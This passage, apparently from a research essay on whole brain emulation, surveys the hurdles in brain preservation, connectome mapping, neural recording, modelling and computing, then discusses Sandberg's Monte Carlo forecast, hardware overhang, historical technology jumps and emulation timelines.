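**Preservation and staining.** Technicians preserve an animal's brain by pumping a fixative through its blood vessels as it dies, so the chemical reaches every part quickly. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain well enough that its connections looked traceable in electron microscope samples. This is harder to achieve with a human who dies in hospital, because their circulation may have been poor for hours. The cubic millimetre of human brain tissue came from a patient having epilepsy surgery, so it does not show how well a whole human brain would be preserved.

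Staining must also be even. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott and colleagues, 2020) identified staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly as a major hurdle to mapping a mouse brain, and newer methods have largely overcome it. A human brain is about 13 times as wide as a mouse brain. Stains spread by diffusion, and the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the distance, so they would need around 180 times as long to reach the middle. Technicians could cut the brain into slabs first, but each cut could lose some tissue.

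**Cutting.** A human brain would yield about 30 billion slices the size of those GridTape collects. If the machines lost only one in a million, 30,000 would be missing. Software can often follow a neuron across one missing slice, but rarely across several in a row. Google used a generative model to fill the small gaps between blocks of tissue in the male fly, Januszewski explains in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. This makes tracing easier, but the filled-in images are only guesses. A more promising approach is to cut thicker sections, which are easier to handle, and mill them away with an ion beam between images.

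Cutting the tissue is also slow. One GridTape machine would take more than eight years to cut a mouse brain and about 20,000 years to cut a human one. Wider blades and thousands of machines could bring that down to a few years.

**Tracing** has a clear method and goal, and it has progressed faster than the other three areas. But nobody knows how many errors an emulation can tolerate. The fly model predicted feeding circuits correctly even though its map lacked more than half of the brain's synapses, but a mouse emulation would have to reproduce far more complex behaviour.

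**Molecular labels.** Applying dyes to a whole brain is a large engineering problem because each additional colour adds to the imaging time and the data. The conceptual hurdle is deciding which molecules to label. PRISM can already image more than 20 separate channels, but its barcodes use most of them. This may be nearly enough if an emulation needs only a few kinds of receptor and ion channel, but if it needs hundreds, researchers will have to infer most of them from the structure. Until they know which molecules an emulation needs, they have a good reason to prefer methods that keep the slices, since technicians can sometimes stain and image these again.

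## What it would take to measure, model and run a brain

A finished map of a mouse brain would show which neurons connect and perhaps which molecules sit at each synapse. To build a running model from it, researchers would also need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron combines its inputs, and how both change with experience. Soon after the Human Brain Project won its funding, Erin McKiernan wrote in Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain* that, for most neurons, nobody knew the complete set of proteins or how they all contributed to signalling. McKiernan added that it was unclear what rules a model should use to change its connections. These questions remain open for every mammal.

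### Recording living neurons

Researchers could get many of the missing numbers by recording neurons at work, but every method has limits. The most precise is patch clamping, in which an experimenter seals a glass pipette onto one cell and measures its voltage more than 10,000 times a second. The seal lasts for minutes or hours, and the work is too slow for large circuits. Neuropixels probes, thin strips of silicon with hundreds of electrodes, detect individual spikes from hundreds or a few thousand neurons, but only neurons close to the probe. The International Brain Laboratory covered 267 areas of the mouse brain by combining 547 probe insertions in 115 mice, so it recorded most of the neurons at different times and in different animals.

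Calcium imaging, which uses proteins that glow when calcium enters a firing neuron, can record far more cells. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons across the top of a mouse's cortex, but at only two frames a second, and a busy neuron can fire more than 20 times between frames. A faster microscope would only partly solve this, because the glow of one widely used protein takes about 150 milliseconds to fall by half. Brain tissue also scatters light, so even the most penetrating of these microscopes can image only 1 to 1.3 millimetres deep.

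Voltage imaging uses proteins in the cell's outer membrane that respond directly to voltage, so it can show single spikes and the smaller voltage changes that lead up to them. But the signal is faint, and the intense light needed to detect it damages the cells. In mouse cortex, one team recorded just over 300 spiking neurons at 400 frames a second for 20 minutes.

All three kinds of recording have improved since 2008, according to Zanichelli and colleagues:

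| Method | Neurons recorded at once, about 2008 | Neurons recorded at once, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand |
| Calcium imaging | A few thousand | About a million in mice, and most of a larval zebrafish's brain |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds | Tens of thousands, in larval zebrafish |

By one estimate, recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold, counting both speed and the number of neurons. Still, the closest attempts at a whole-brain recording fall short of 90% of the neurons, covering about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. They usually record 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to catch every spike.

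A mouse is much further off, especially if recording speed counts as well as the number of neurons. Recording a million neurons twice a second gives two million measurements a second. Zanichelli and colleagues use a benchmark of 200 measurements per neuron per second, which for the mouse's 70 million neurons would require 14 billion a second, or 7,000 times as many. Reaching that would take about 33 years if capacity kept growing as fast as it has since 2008, or 55 years at the average rate since the 1980s, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at fivefold per decade. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because scattering and heating limit how much light researchers can usefully send into a living brain.

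Human brains are even harder to record from. The optical methods require genetic engineering, which rules them out in people for now, and a single Neuropixels probe in a human brain has recorded only about 100 neurons at once.

None of these methods tracks the brain's chemistry well. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, while a mouse brain contains at least 500 different peptides.

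### Why watching is not enough

Even a perfect recording may fit several different models. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and C's activity depends on theirs:

c = w₁a + w₂b

Here a, b and c are firing rates, and w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two connections. Suppose also that A and B respond to the same sights, so they always fire at the same rate, and that C always fires twice as fast as either. These three models all fit perfectly:

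| Model | w₁ | w₂ | Change in C if A alone fires 10 more spikes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons excite C equally | 1 | 1 | +10 |
| Only A affects C | 2 | 0 | +20 |
| A excites C and B inhibits it | 3 | −1 | +30 |

The recordings reveal only the sum of the two strengths, and recording for longer doesn't help. But the models predict different results when an experimenter stimulates A alone, so that experiment can show which is right.

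The activity of two real neurons seldom matches exactly, so more data would help a little. If the correlation between A and B is r, separating their effects takes about 1/(1 − r²) times as much recording as for uncorrelated neurons. For a correlation of 0.99, that is 50 times as much. A connectome also narrows the options. If it shows no synapse from B to C, only the second model is left. If it shows that both neurons excite C, the third model is wrong, but w₁ could still be 0.5 and w₂ 1.5.

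In a real brain, feedback loops and unrecorded neurons make the ambiguity much worse. Experimenters can reduce it by stimulating or silencing chosen neurons, as they did in the worm. In mice, they can activate single cells with focused light, but only as deep as the light reaches. Larval zebrafish are transparent, but the larval stage is too short to test all 100,000 neurons systematically.

### Inferring function from structure

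Since nobody will be able to record or stimulate every neuron in a large brain, most of the parameters in a mammalian emulation will have to come from the scan. The central conceptual hurdle is that nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour can be inferred from its shape and molecules. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov et al., 2026) proposes a way to find out. The paper has 25 authors, including Haspel, Payne, Shiu and others whose work on worms, mice and flies appears above, so the plan has wide support among people who build these maps and models.

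It would work roughly as follows:

1. Take living tissue, stimulate its cells or apply drugs, and record how individual synapses and neurons respond.
2. Preserve the same tissue and image its structure and molecules.
3. Train a machine learning model to predict the responses from the images. The model should give a range of likely values for each parameter, since the images will leave some uncertainty.
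4. Apply the model to a brain for which only a scan exists.

For training data, researchers would need recordings from many kinds of synapse and neuron, but not from a whole mouse brain.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. The classifier that identifies neurotransmitters in images of fly brains is another partial success.

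But size explains only part of a synapse's strength, and an electron microscope image may not show whether a synapse is active or silent. Labelling the receptors should help, although Kording and colleagues warn that the number of receptors is not the same as the strength of the synapse. Strength also depends on how the receptors are arranged and on small chemical changes that switch proteins on or off. Current antibodies may not detect some of these changes, and others may disappear after death.

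The data do not exist yet either. Kording and colleagues expect to need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse, with several kinds of disturbance for each. They compare the task to AlphaFold, the AI system that learned to predict protein shapes from a large, standardised collection of examples. The comparison is encouraging, but synapses look harder than proteins because a synapse's strength changes with recent activity and with the neuromodulators around it. The same image could therefore correctly correspond to several strengths.

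Like Sandberg and Bostrom, they suggest testing the method on the retina first. They write that "the program fails" if the method fails even there. If it works, much of what remains is the engineering problem of collecting enough examples.

### Measuring cell types or fitting activity

For now, modellers have to get their parameters in other ways, such as measuring a sample of each cell type and assuming that the rest behave similarly. The Allen Institute has used this approach to model a column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. About 52,000 of them are modelled in detail, and simpler neurons surround them so that the column does not end abruptly. The team took the cell types and connection strengths from many experiments, then adjusted the connections until the column's responses to moving stripes resembled recordings from living mice.

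The model predicted some features of the cortex's wiring that independent experiments later confirmed. However, a 2023 study found that the electrical currents in its layers did not match those in real mice. The researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. So the model had some of its mechanism wrong even though its firing rates were about right, as in the example of neurons A and B.

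Another way is to start from measured activity and search for parameters that reproduce it. Fudan University fitted its human-sized model, the Digital Brain, to fMRI data, which track blood flow. The model's correlation with the real signal was above 0.98 in the regions that received its input and 0.75 across the cortex. But each cube of brain in the model was three millimetres wide and would hold about two million neurons on average, and the fMRI signal takes around ten seconds to rise and fall. An enormous number of different networks could produce the same blurred signal, so the fit is very weak evidence that any individual neuron is right.

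Cell-type measurements and recordings work better together, because the measurements limit the possible values and the recordings help choose among them. But both still depend on data from the right brain regions, and errors in millions of estimates could add up. Kording and colleagues note that artificial neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers surprisingly well, but nobody knows whether brain models would. The researchers suggest recalibrating an assembled model against large-scale measurements, such as average activity.

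### Predicting activity without copying the mechanism

A third group of modellers trains a neural network to predict recordings directly, without modelling the biology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a leading example, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025. The network learned from 900 minutes of recordings of about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. One part computes what the mouse's eye sees, another takes in data on its behaviour, a shared core processes both, and a final part predicts each neuron's activity.

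The network predicted responses to videos that were not in its training data, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same orientations and positions in the image as the real ones. Wang and colleagues trained the core on eight mice. When they kept it fixed and retrained only the outer parts for a new mouse, the predictions were better than those of a network trained on that mouse alone, so the core had learned something that mice have in common.

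This is an impressive simulation of part of the visual cortex, but not an emulation. The units in the core do not correspond to real neurons, so nobody can remove a particular synapse and see what happens. The method also does not bypass the central hurdle in a whole brain, since it can predict only neurons that someone has recorded. It could still be very useful, for example in choosing which videos to show in the next experiment.

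ZAPBench, a benchmark for larval zebrafish, tests predictions of activity across a larger part of a brain. A model receives ten seconds of calcium recordings from more than 70,000 neurons, taken once a second, and must predict the next 30 seconds. The model's score is the average difference between the predicted and real activity of each neuron. Teams can compare their models on the same task, and once the wiring of the recorded fish is available, they can test whether adding it to a model improves the predictions.

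The score has a drawback for emulation, though, because it can favor a model that predicts no activity over one that behaves as the real neuron might have. Suppose a neuron is active in one second out of ten, at unpredictable times, and its activity is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. A model that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.1. A model that is active just as often as the real neuron, but at different random times, has an error of 0.18. The test also reveals little about individual spikes because it uses only one measurement a second.

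Predictive models can move closer to the mechanism if their training includes perturbations. Cowley and colleagues modelled how male flies court females, using the behaviour of 459 pairs. In each experiment they silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male, and during training they switched off the matching unit in the model. The model's units later had a modest correlation of 0.35 with the activity of real neurons, accounting for about 12% of the variation, even though the training used no neural recordings.

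### Learning and the body

A species-generic emulation has to learn, so its synapses must change as it runs. Short-term changes are fairly easy to model. In a common model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's store of transmitter, and the store then refills. If every spike releases half of what remains, three spikes in quick succession release 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the original store. Researchers can measure such effects with patch clamps.

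Long-term changes are much harder. A standard rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed:

Δw = A · e^(−t/τ) if the sender fires first

Δw = −B · e^(−t/τ) if the receiver fires first

Here t is the time between the two spikes, τ is a few tens of milliseconds, and A and B set the size of the change. The rule fits the results of some experiments but misses the effects of firing rates and bursts. Real changes also depend on neuromodulators and proteins inside the synapse. They develop over hours or days, which makes them hard to observe in living tissue.

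Small errors in these rules could grow large over time. If a model strengthened a synapse 1% too much every hour, the synapse would be 2.7 times too strong after 100 hours. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) left plasticity out of their human-sized simulation because there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

The body looks like a smaller obstacle. Physics programs developed for robotics can already simulate limbs, muscles and contact with the ground. Some researchers argue that an emulation needs a close copy of the original body, because motor skills depend on the exact size and weight of its limbs and because hormones constantly affect the brain. Others reply that people keep their memories and personalities after losing a limb or receiving an artificial ear. This reply is persuasive, but people adjust to such changes by learning,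 so it applies only if the emulation can learn too. For a species-generic emulation, a typical body with realistic hormones is probably enough.

### Testing whether a model is faithful

The field has no agreed test of success. One approach, used in ZAPBench, is to test how well a model predicts neural activity. Another proposal is the "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal has to behave like a real one in new situations. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams. This tests what matters most to an observer, but a model could pass without reproducing the brain's mechanisms, and nobody has developed the idea into a working benchmark.

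Kording and colleagues propose tests at three scales, which the community would agree on before anyone announces results:

- **Synapses:** predict the size and timing of their responses, including under drugs that the model has not encountered.
- **Cells:** predict how a neuron's firing changes with its input and when its ion channels are altered.
- **Circuits:** predict how a population responds when experimenters stimulate or silence some of its neurons.

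Tests that use new perturbations are the most demanding. All three models of neurons A, B and C would pass a test of ordinary activity, but only the correct one would pass a test in which A fired alone. A good test suite would also cover behaviour and learning, and would allow for the brain's own noise.

Kording and colleagues write that recent high-profile announcements have met legitimate scepticism that is hard to rebut without tests agreed in advance. They cite coverage of Eon's fly.

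### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Nobody can say how much computing power an emulation needs without knowing how much detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. For fairly simple models, however, arithmetic speed is no longer the main limit.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would require about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one modern graphics processor can perform. But the model would fill one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest processor they considered holds 288 gigabytes. Storing the model would therefore take four to eight processors, which would have to exchange spikes constantly. Over the past two decades, the arithmetic speed of chips has tripled every two years, while the speed of memory has grown 1.6-fold and that of the connections between chips 1.4-fold.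 At those rates, arithmetic becomes 243 times faster in ten years, memory about 10 times and connections about 5 times.

The newest simulations show how large models have become:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point neurons |
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons |
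| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed biophysical neurons |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons |

Feng and colleagues ran CerebroSim on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, only about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum. Such a low figure is expected when processors spend most of their time waiting for data. The average message between processors was 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages going the same way. It also sends some of them early, so that the network delay overlaps with the delay a spike would have in a real brain.

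CerebroSim can save the most memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed each time a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. Regenerating synapses would not work for an emulation, because it requires synapses that are random and never change. An emulation would have to store measured or learning synapses individually, so it would need more memory than CerebroSim for the same number of synapses.

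Event-driven computing is a more promising way to save computation, because it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. A conventional simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. If the neurons fire four times a second on average, an event-driven simulation updates each synapse an average of only four times a second. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models that change continuously are difficult to run this way.

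CerebroSim is a major advance in computing but only a small one toward emulation. Its large-scale wiring comes from MRI scans, its synaptic strengths are random, and it has no body. More powerful machines would not fix these limitations. The Allen Institute says that even with far more computing power, scientists might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules. Feng and colleagues themselves say that a key challenge is the scarcity of detailed, large-scale recordings.

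## How gradual research could still end in sudden success

Computers can already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody has the wiring map or the recordings of neural activity needed to make it work like a real one. When the parts of a technology advance this unevenly, decades of steady work can pass without producing a working whole. One may then follow soon after the slowest part catches up. So even if brain emulation requires overcoming a long chain of hurdles, success could still come suddenly.

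### Serial and parallel steps

Suppose emulation takes five steps of eight years each, and each must be finished before the next can begin, so the project lasts 40 years. A discovery that instantly completes one step saves eight years. At the start, it would hardly be a breakthrough in the sense used here, because most of the difficulty and 32 years of work would remain. After 32 years, when only the last step is left, such a discovery would finish the project. Anyone who counted only working emulations would have seen none for 32 years and then a complete success.

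If five steps each take eight years and don't depend on one another, five teams can work at once and finish in eight years. The slowest step determines the total. If four steps take eight years and one takes twenty, the project takes twenty years, and speeding up any of the four shorter steps wouldn't make it any shorter.

Most real projects mix the two patterns. Suppose that better scanning methods take 15 years to develop, and that a method for turning scans into models takes 25, with both efforts starting now. Five years of tests on mice follow, and then five years of work on a human brain. These durations are invented, but they show how the savings combine:

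| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 35 years |
| Scanning methods take 5 years instead of 15 | 35 years |
| Modelling methods take 5 years instead of 25 | 25 years |
| Both | 15 years |

Faster scanning shortens the time to brain emulation by ten years, but only if modelling is also fast. Progress in one field can therefore seem to achieve little until another field advances too.

Brain emulation needs all of its components, so uncertainty about each one makes the finish later than their separate forecasts suggest. If three independent components each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready is only 12.5%. For an even chance of having all three, each would need about a 79% chance. The delay is smaller if the components tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they share funding.

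### Which steps have to wait

Much of the physical work on a brain can be done in parallel. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, finishing a scan in one month instead of a year takes twelve times as many microscopes and robots. The chemical preparation still takes several weeks, no matter how many machines a project has.

Much of the development can also happen in parallel. The same post argues that teams can build microscopes and scan mouse brains while others work out the rules by which neurons respond and learn. But testing a mouse emulation means little until those rules are known at least in outline, and a project should not scan a person before the mouse test succeeds. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it failed to record an essential molecule cannot scan the brain again.

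Some research is serial because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Sandberg (2010) made this point about AI in *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. He suggested that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten, although the person-years are the same. He added that emulation could get stuck on its neuroscience in a similar way.

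In experiments on learning, for example, neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to develop working synapses. A laboratory can grow thousands of dishes at once, but ten rounds of experiments, each based on the results of the previous one, would take 10 to 30 months for growth alone.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a simulation to estimate when a human emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for the uncertain quantities, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. In his model, emulation arrives when the last of three components does:

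T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Each run works as follows:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The distribution centres on detailed electrophysiology, around level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, with a spread of about one level. The level determines the computing power required.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
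3. Draw a curve for future computing power per dollar. The curve fits historical data but eventually levels off. Hardware arrives when the budget can buy enough computing power.
4. Draw a date within 30 years of 2014 for the start of serious research on scanning whole brains and interpreting the scans.
5. Add the time that scanning takes, from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of ten years. About one draw in six is negative, and the model drops the minus sign.
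6. Add the time that neuroscience takes to turn a scan into a running model, from a much broader distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, a quarter reached it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% reached it before 2040. Hardware was the last component to be ready in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Scanning and neuroscience start on the same date in each run, so neuroscience finishes last more often than scanning partly because its duration is much more uncertain.

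The results depend heavily on the computing data. The main version uses figures that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Sandberg also tried an older dataset by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing improves exponentially without levelling off.

| Version | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs where hardware never suffices | Last component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
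| Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, scanning 8%, neuroscience 35% |
| Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Hardware 32%, scanning 17%, neuroscience 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

The Nordhaus version's earlier median makes it look more optimistic than it is, because the median excludes failed runs. With those included, it gives about a 25% chance of emulation by 2059, while the main version gives 40% by 2064. The Nordhaus curves probably level off so low that many runs that would have succeeded late never succeed, and losing those late successes makes the median earlier.

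All these dates are forecasts from 2014, and some of the assumptions are out of date. If every starting year in the 30-year window was equally likely, the average start was 2029. It is debatable whether serious work on scanning whole brains has begun. If it has not begun by the end of 2026, the average start becomes about 2035, and the scanning and neuroscience dates also shift six years later.

Sandberg wrote that the model largely combines his own guesses. He considered neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because forecasters don't know which past projects resemble it. By the time they know enough to choose a comparison, it may be too late for it to help. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. Its most useful result is therefore the connection between which component comes last and how much warning people get, rather than the median.

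### Warning, surprise and hardware overhang

If hardware is the last component to be ready, researchers can already emulate small animals, and everyone can see that emulating larger brains requires only cheaper computers. If neuroscience comes last, the field may seem to have stagnated for years, and outsiders may stop watching it. A discovery could then suddenly make emulation possible. If scanning comes last, the first scans may be so scarce that people run many copies of a few brains.

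A late discovery could also come when there is already a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this, for AI, as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful systems already exist when the software for one is ready. Sandberg's 2010 post explains that if computing power is the bottleneck, the first system will use nearly all the hardware its builders can afford, so they will need more hardware to run additional copies. If knowledge is the bottleneck, computers keep improving during the delay, and the builders can run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately. He applied the argument to brain emulations as well.

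*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a similar sequence. Computers match the power of a human brain, but nobody knows how to program them with human-level intelligence. Later, researchers learn to model small units of the brain well enough to copy a whole one. Since a copy can work and needs no upbringing or training, investors pay for many copies as soon as they are profitable. Hanson expected a "sharp transition", although the research leading up to it could be slow.

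Sandberg's 2014 model measures the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million could run when emulation first becomes possible. He thought one emulation for $1 million would be roughly competitive with a human worker. If hardware is the last hurdle, the number is between 0.001 and 1. If scanning or neuroscience is last, it can reach billions or more. These extreme cases occur only if the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and this is discovered after computers have improved enormously. Sandberg was unsure how plausible they are.

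His 2010 conclusion, that a late arrival of AI could hardly be smooth, is less certain for emulation. Decades of further neuroscience might show that a brain model needs far more detail than researchers had hoped, and simulating that detail could use up the computing power gained in the meantime. Expensive scanning could also slow how quickly new people are emulated, although it would not limit copies of someone already scanned.

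### Hanson's objection to a cost floor

Hanson praised the 2014 model but rejected its treatment of computing costs. In an early version, based on Nordhaus's data, costs approached a permanent floor by about 2040, so in many runs emulation never became affordable. Hanson could believe that progress would slow, but not that it would soon stop for good while artificial computers still cost far more to run than biological brains, which seem far from optimal themselves. He also objected that the budget never grows, which seemed to imply that economic growth would end.

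His criticism of the budget is right but matters little for the next few decades. If budgets grew by 3% a year, they would be 4.4 times as large after 50 years, about the same gain as two doublings of computing power per dollar. Over 200 years they would grow almost 370-fold, so "never" in the model means never on a fixed budget.

The floor is less absurd than Hanson suggests, because the model compares a brain with a detailed simulation of one. Calculating how a protein folds and moves can take far more work than letting a real protein do it. So a computer could be much better than a brain at ordinary thinking and still be too expensive to use for simulating a brain protein by protein. Hanson's objection is stronger if an emulation only needs to simulate neurons and synapses.

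Sandberg's exponential version removes the floor, but its median arrival date is 2115, half a century later than the main version's. A single exponential follows the long-run trend in computing and doesn't capture the faster growth of recent decades. Arrival dates therefore depend at least as much on the speed of improvement as on whether it ever stops.

### What would come last today

Hardware no longer looks like the most likely final bottleneck, unless an emulation needs much more detail than single neurons and their main compartments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human model with fairly realistic neurons that can also learn would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip. By its figures, the synapses alone would take up three to five petabytes, enough to fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so an estimate near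 40,000 seems safer.

At the post's rate of $2 per chip per hour, 40,000 chips would cost $80,000 an hour, or about $700 million a year. That is within the largest budgets in Sandberg's model. According to the post's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 1,000 emulations using all of them, or ten using 1%.

By this estimate, there is already an overhang in the number of chips, but not in cost. An emulation running at human speed would cost $80,000 an hour, 400 times what the senior professional in the post's comparison earns. A discovery tomorrow might therefore excite scientists without leading to the rapid copying that Hanson described. If the price halved every two years, however, an emulation would cost about $78 an hour after twenty years. This could take longer because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic.

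With hardware less of a constraint, neuroscience or scanning seems more likely to be the last component in Sandberg's framework. The 8% he gave scanning is probably too low, because his model puts no limit on the cost of a scan. According to the forum post, scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion at current prices, a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. Expansion microscopy might bring this down to about $4 billion, but nobody has combined its fastest optics with the best tissue preparation.

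For a human emulation, this makes complete surprise less likely. If someone learned to predict from a scan how neurons behave, there would still be no human scan to use. Researchers would probably demonstrate the method on a retina, a fly or a mouse, and the world would have years of warning while a large, visible project imaged a human brain. Human emulation could succeed suddenly only if a human brain were mapped before anyone could interpret the map. Governments or companies might pay for such a map for medical reasons, but the cost makes this seem unlikely soon.

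Smaller animals are much closer to Sandberg's surprise scenario. The worm's wiring diagram has been available since 1986, and simulating it has never required a supercomputer, yet for decades outsiders could reasonably say that nothing was happening. The fly's brain is now in the same position. If researchers discovered general rules for learning and internal states, they could add them to the existing fly model fairly quickly. The mouse could be next if teams finish mapping its brain before anyone knows how to turn the map into a model.

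The two components also influence each other, which Sandberg's model leaves out. Better scans give neuroscientists more examples of how structure relates to function, and as neuroscientists understand more, they learn what a scan must include. This feedback could shorten both tasks, but it also makes it less likely that one will be finished while the other has barely started.

### How often technologies jump

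*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. The researchers extended each past trend and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new invention represented. For example, if a record had been rising by 1 metre a year and then exceeded the expected value by 100 metres, the jump would be 100 years. They found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress.

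About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The average rate was 0.1% per trend per year, which implies a chance of about 4% over 40 years. Large jumps contributed 14% of total progress. AI Impacts (2015) treats these numbers as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends for looking likely to jump.

Several jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. The first aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade, but they could not cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved for 16 years without affecting the record for the crossing. In 1919 a plane had enough range to cross, and it did so about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Anyone following the progress of aircraft could have anticipated this jump, even though nothing in the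 transatlantic records pointed to it.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable is an even clearer example, since an unfinished cable carries no messages. Before it opened in 1858, messages crossed by ship, which took more than a week. For short messages, the cable's gain in speed was equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But a 98-word message took 16 hours to send, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

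An emulation resembles these cases if it works only when every essential part is present. The fly model is evidence against an exact parallel. It predicts feeding and grooming even though its map lacks more than half the synapses and it has no neuromodulation or learning. An incomplete brain model can therefore produce a few correct reflexes, unlike a half-finished cable, which is useless. Behaviour may improve gradually as the model does, with a sharper threshold only for abilities that need many parts at once.

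Nuclear weapons are a better example of a late discovery. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose only from around 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. They relied on recently discovered physics, a chain reaction with a threshold, and an enormous project that began soon after people realized such weapons were possible. Yet AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. A first emulation could likewise be a huge technical advance but very poor value for money.

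These comparisons don't settle whether emulation is likely to jump. Grace asks whether technologies with many parts progress more smoothly, since a jump in one part has less effect on the whole. That would favour a gradual arrival, but the researchers had not tested it. They found that jumps were more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. This suggests that the number of simulated neurons is more likely to jump than how faithfully a simulation reproduces an animal. The number of neurons has already jumped in the human-sized simulations.

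### Fifteen months of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project shows how slow preparation can lead to rapid output without any single discovery. When the project began in 1990, many scientists doubted that it could meet its 2005 target, according to NHGRI, the US genome research institute. *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition* reports that the share of the genome the project had sequenced rose from 10% to 90% in 15 months. The project announced a draft in June 2000 and an essentially complete sequence in April 2003, two years early.

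In *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, Francis Collins (1999) attributed the acceleration in sequencing to better machines, automation and changes in how the laboratories organised the work. Pilot projects and the completed genome of *C. elegans* had also shown that the methods worked. Years of preparation, partly done one step after another, allowed the consortium to divide the genome among 16 centres, which could then sequence different regions at the same time.

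Brain scanning could follow this pattern. Once a team can reliably preserve, stain, image and trace tissue, thousands of machines can process different pieces at once, and the completed share of a map could rise very quickly after years near zero. Like Eon's forecast of falling costs, the comparison fits scanning much better than modelling. Researchers could sequence one region of the genome without first explaining another, but experiments on how neurons learn often depend on earlier results.

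The final stage of sequencing the genome is also less encouraging, because progress slowed. The 2003 sequence took 13 years and covered about 92% of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. The remaining 8% took another 19 years, until March 2022. Much of it consisted of long repeats that the original methods could not put in order, so scientists needed new laboratory and computing techniques. Extrapolating from the fast months would not have predicted this delay.

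Biologists could use the genome long before it was complete. An incomplete brain emulation might be similarly useful, depending on what is missing. A model might still work with 8% of its synapses missing, if the gaps were scattered, but it could not reach the fourth rung without rules for learning, even with a perfect map.

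## How long it may take, with and without advanced AI

Forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the 2040s to well into the next century. They differ partly because forecasters define success differently, and partly because few account for AI that could do the research itself.

### Forecasts and what they count as success

Schons expects an accurate, well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons between 2029 and 2034. He thinks the first animal will most likely be a larval zebrafish and that the project would cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

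He calls these estimates optimistic. Either project could easily cost ten times as much. He also allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, so his range for a human emulation extends almost to 2100. His standard for success is fairly close to the fourth rung. He wants a model with hormones, some non-neuronal cells and synapses that change with experience, but he doesn't expect it to copy a particular individual.

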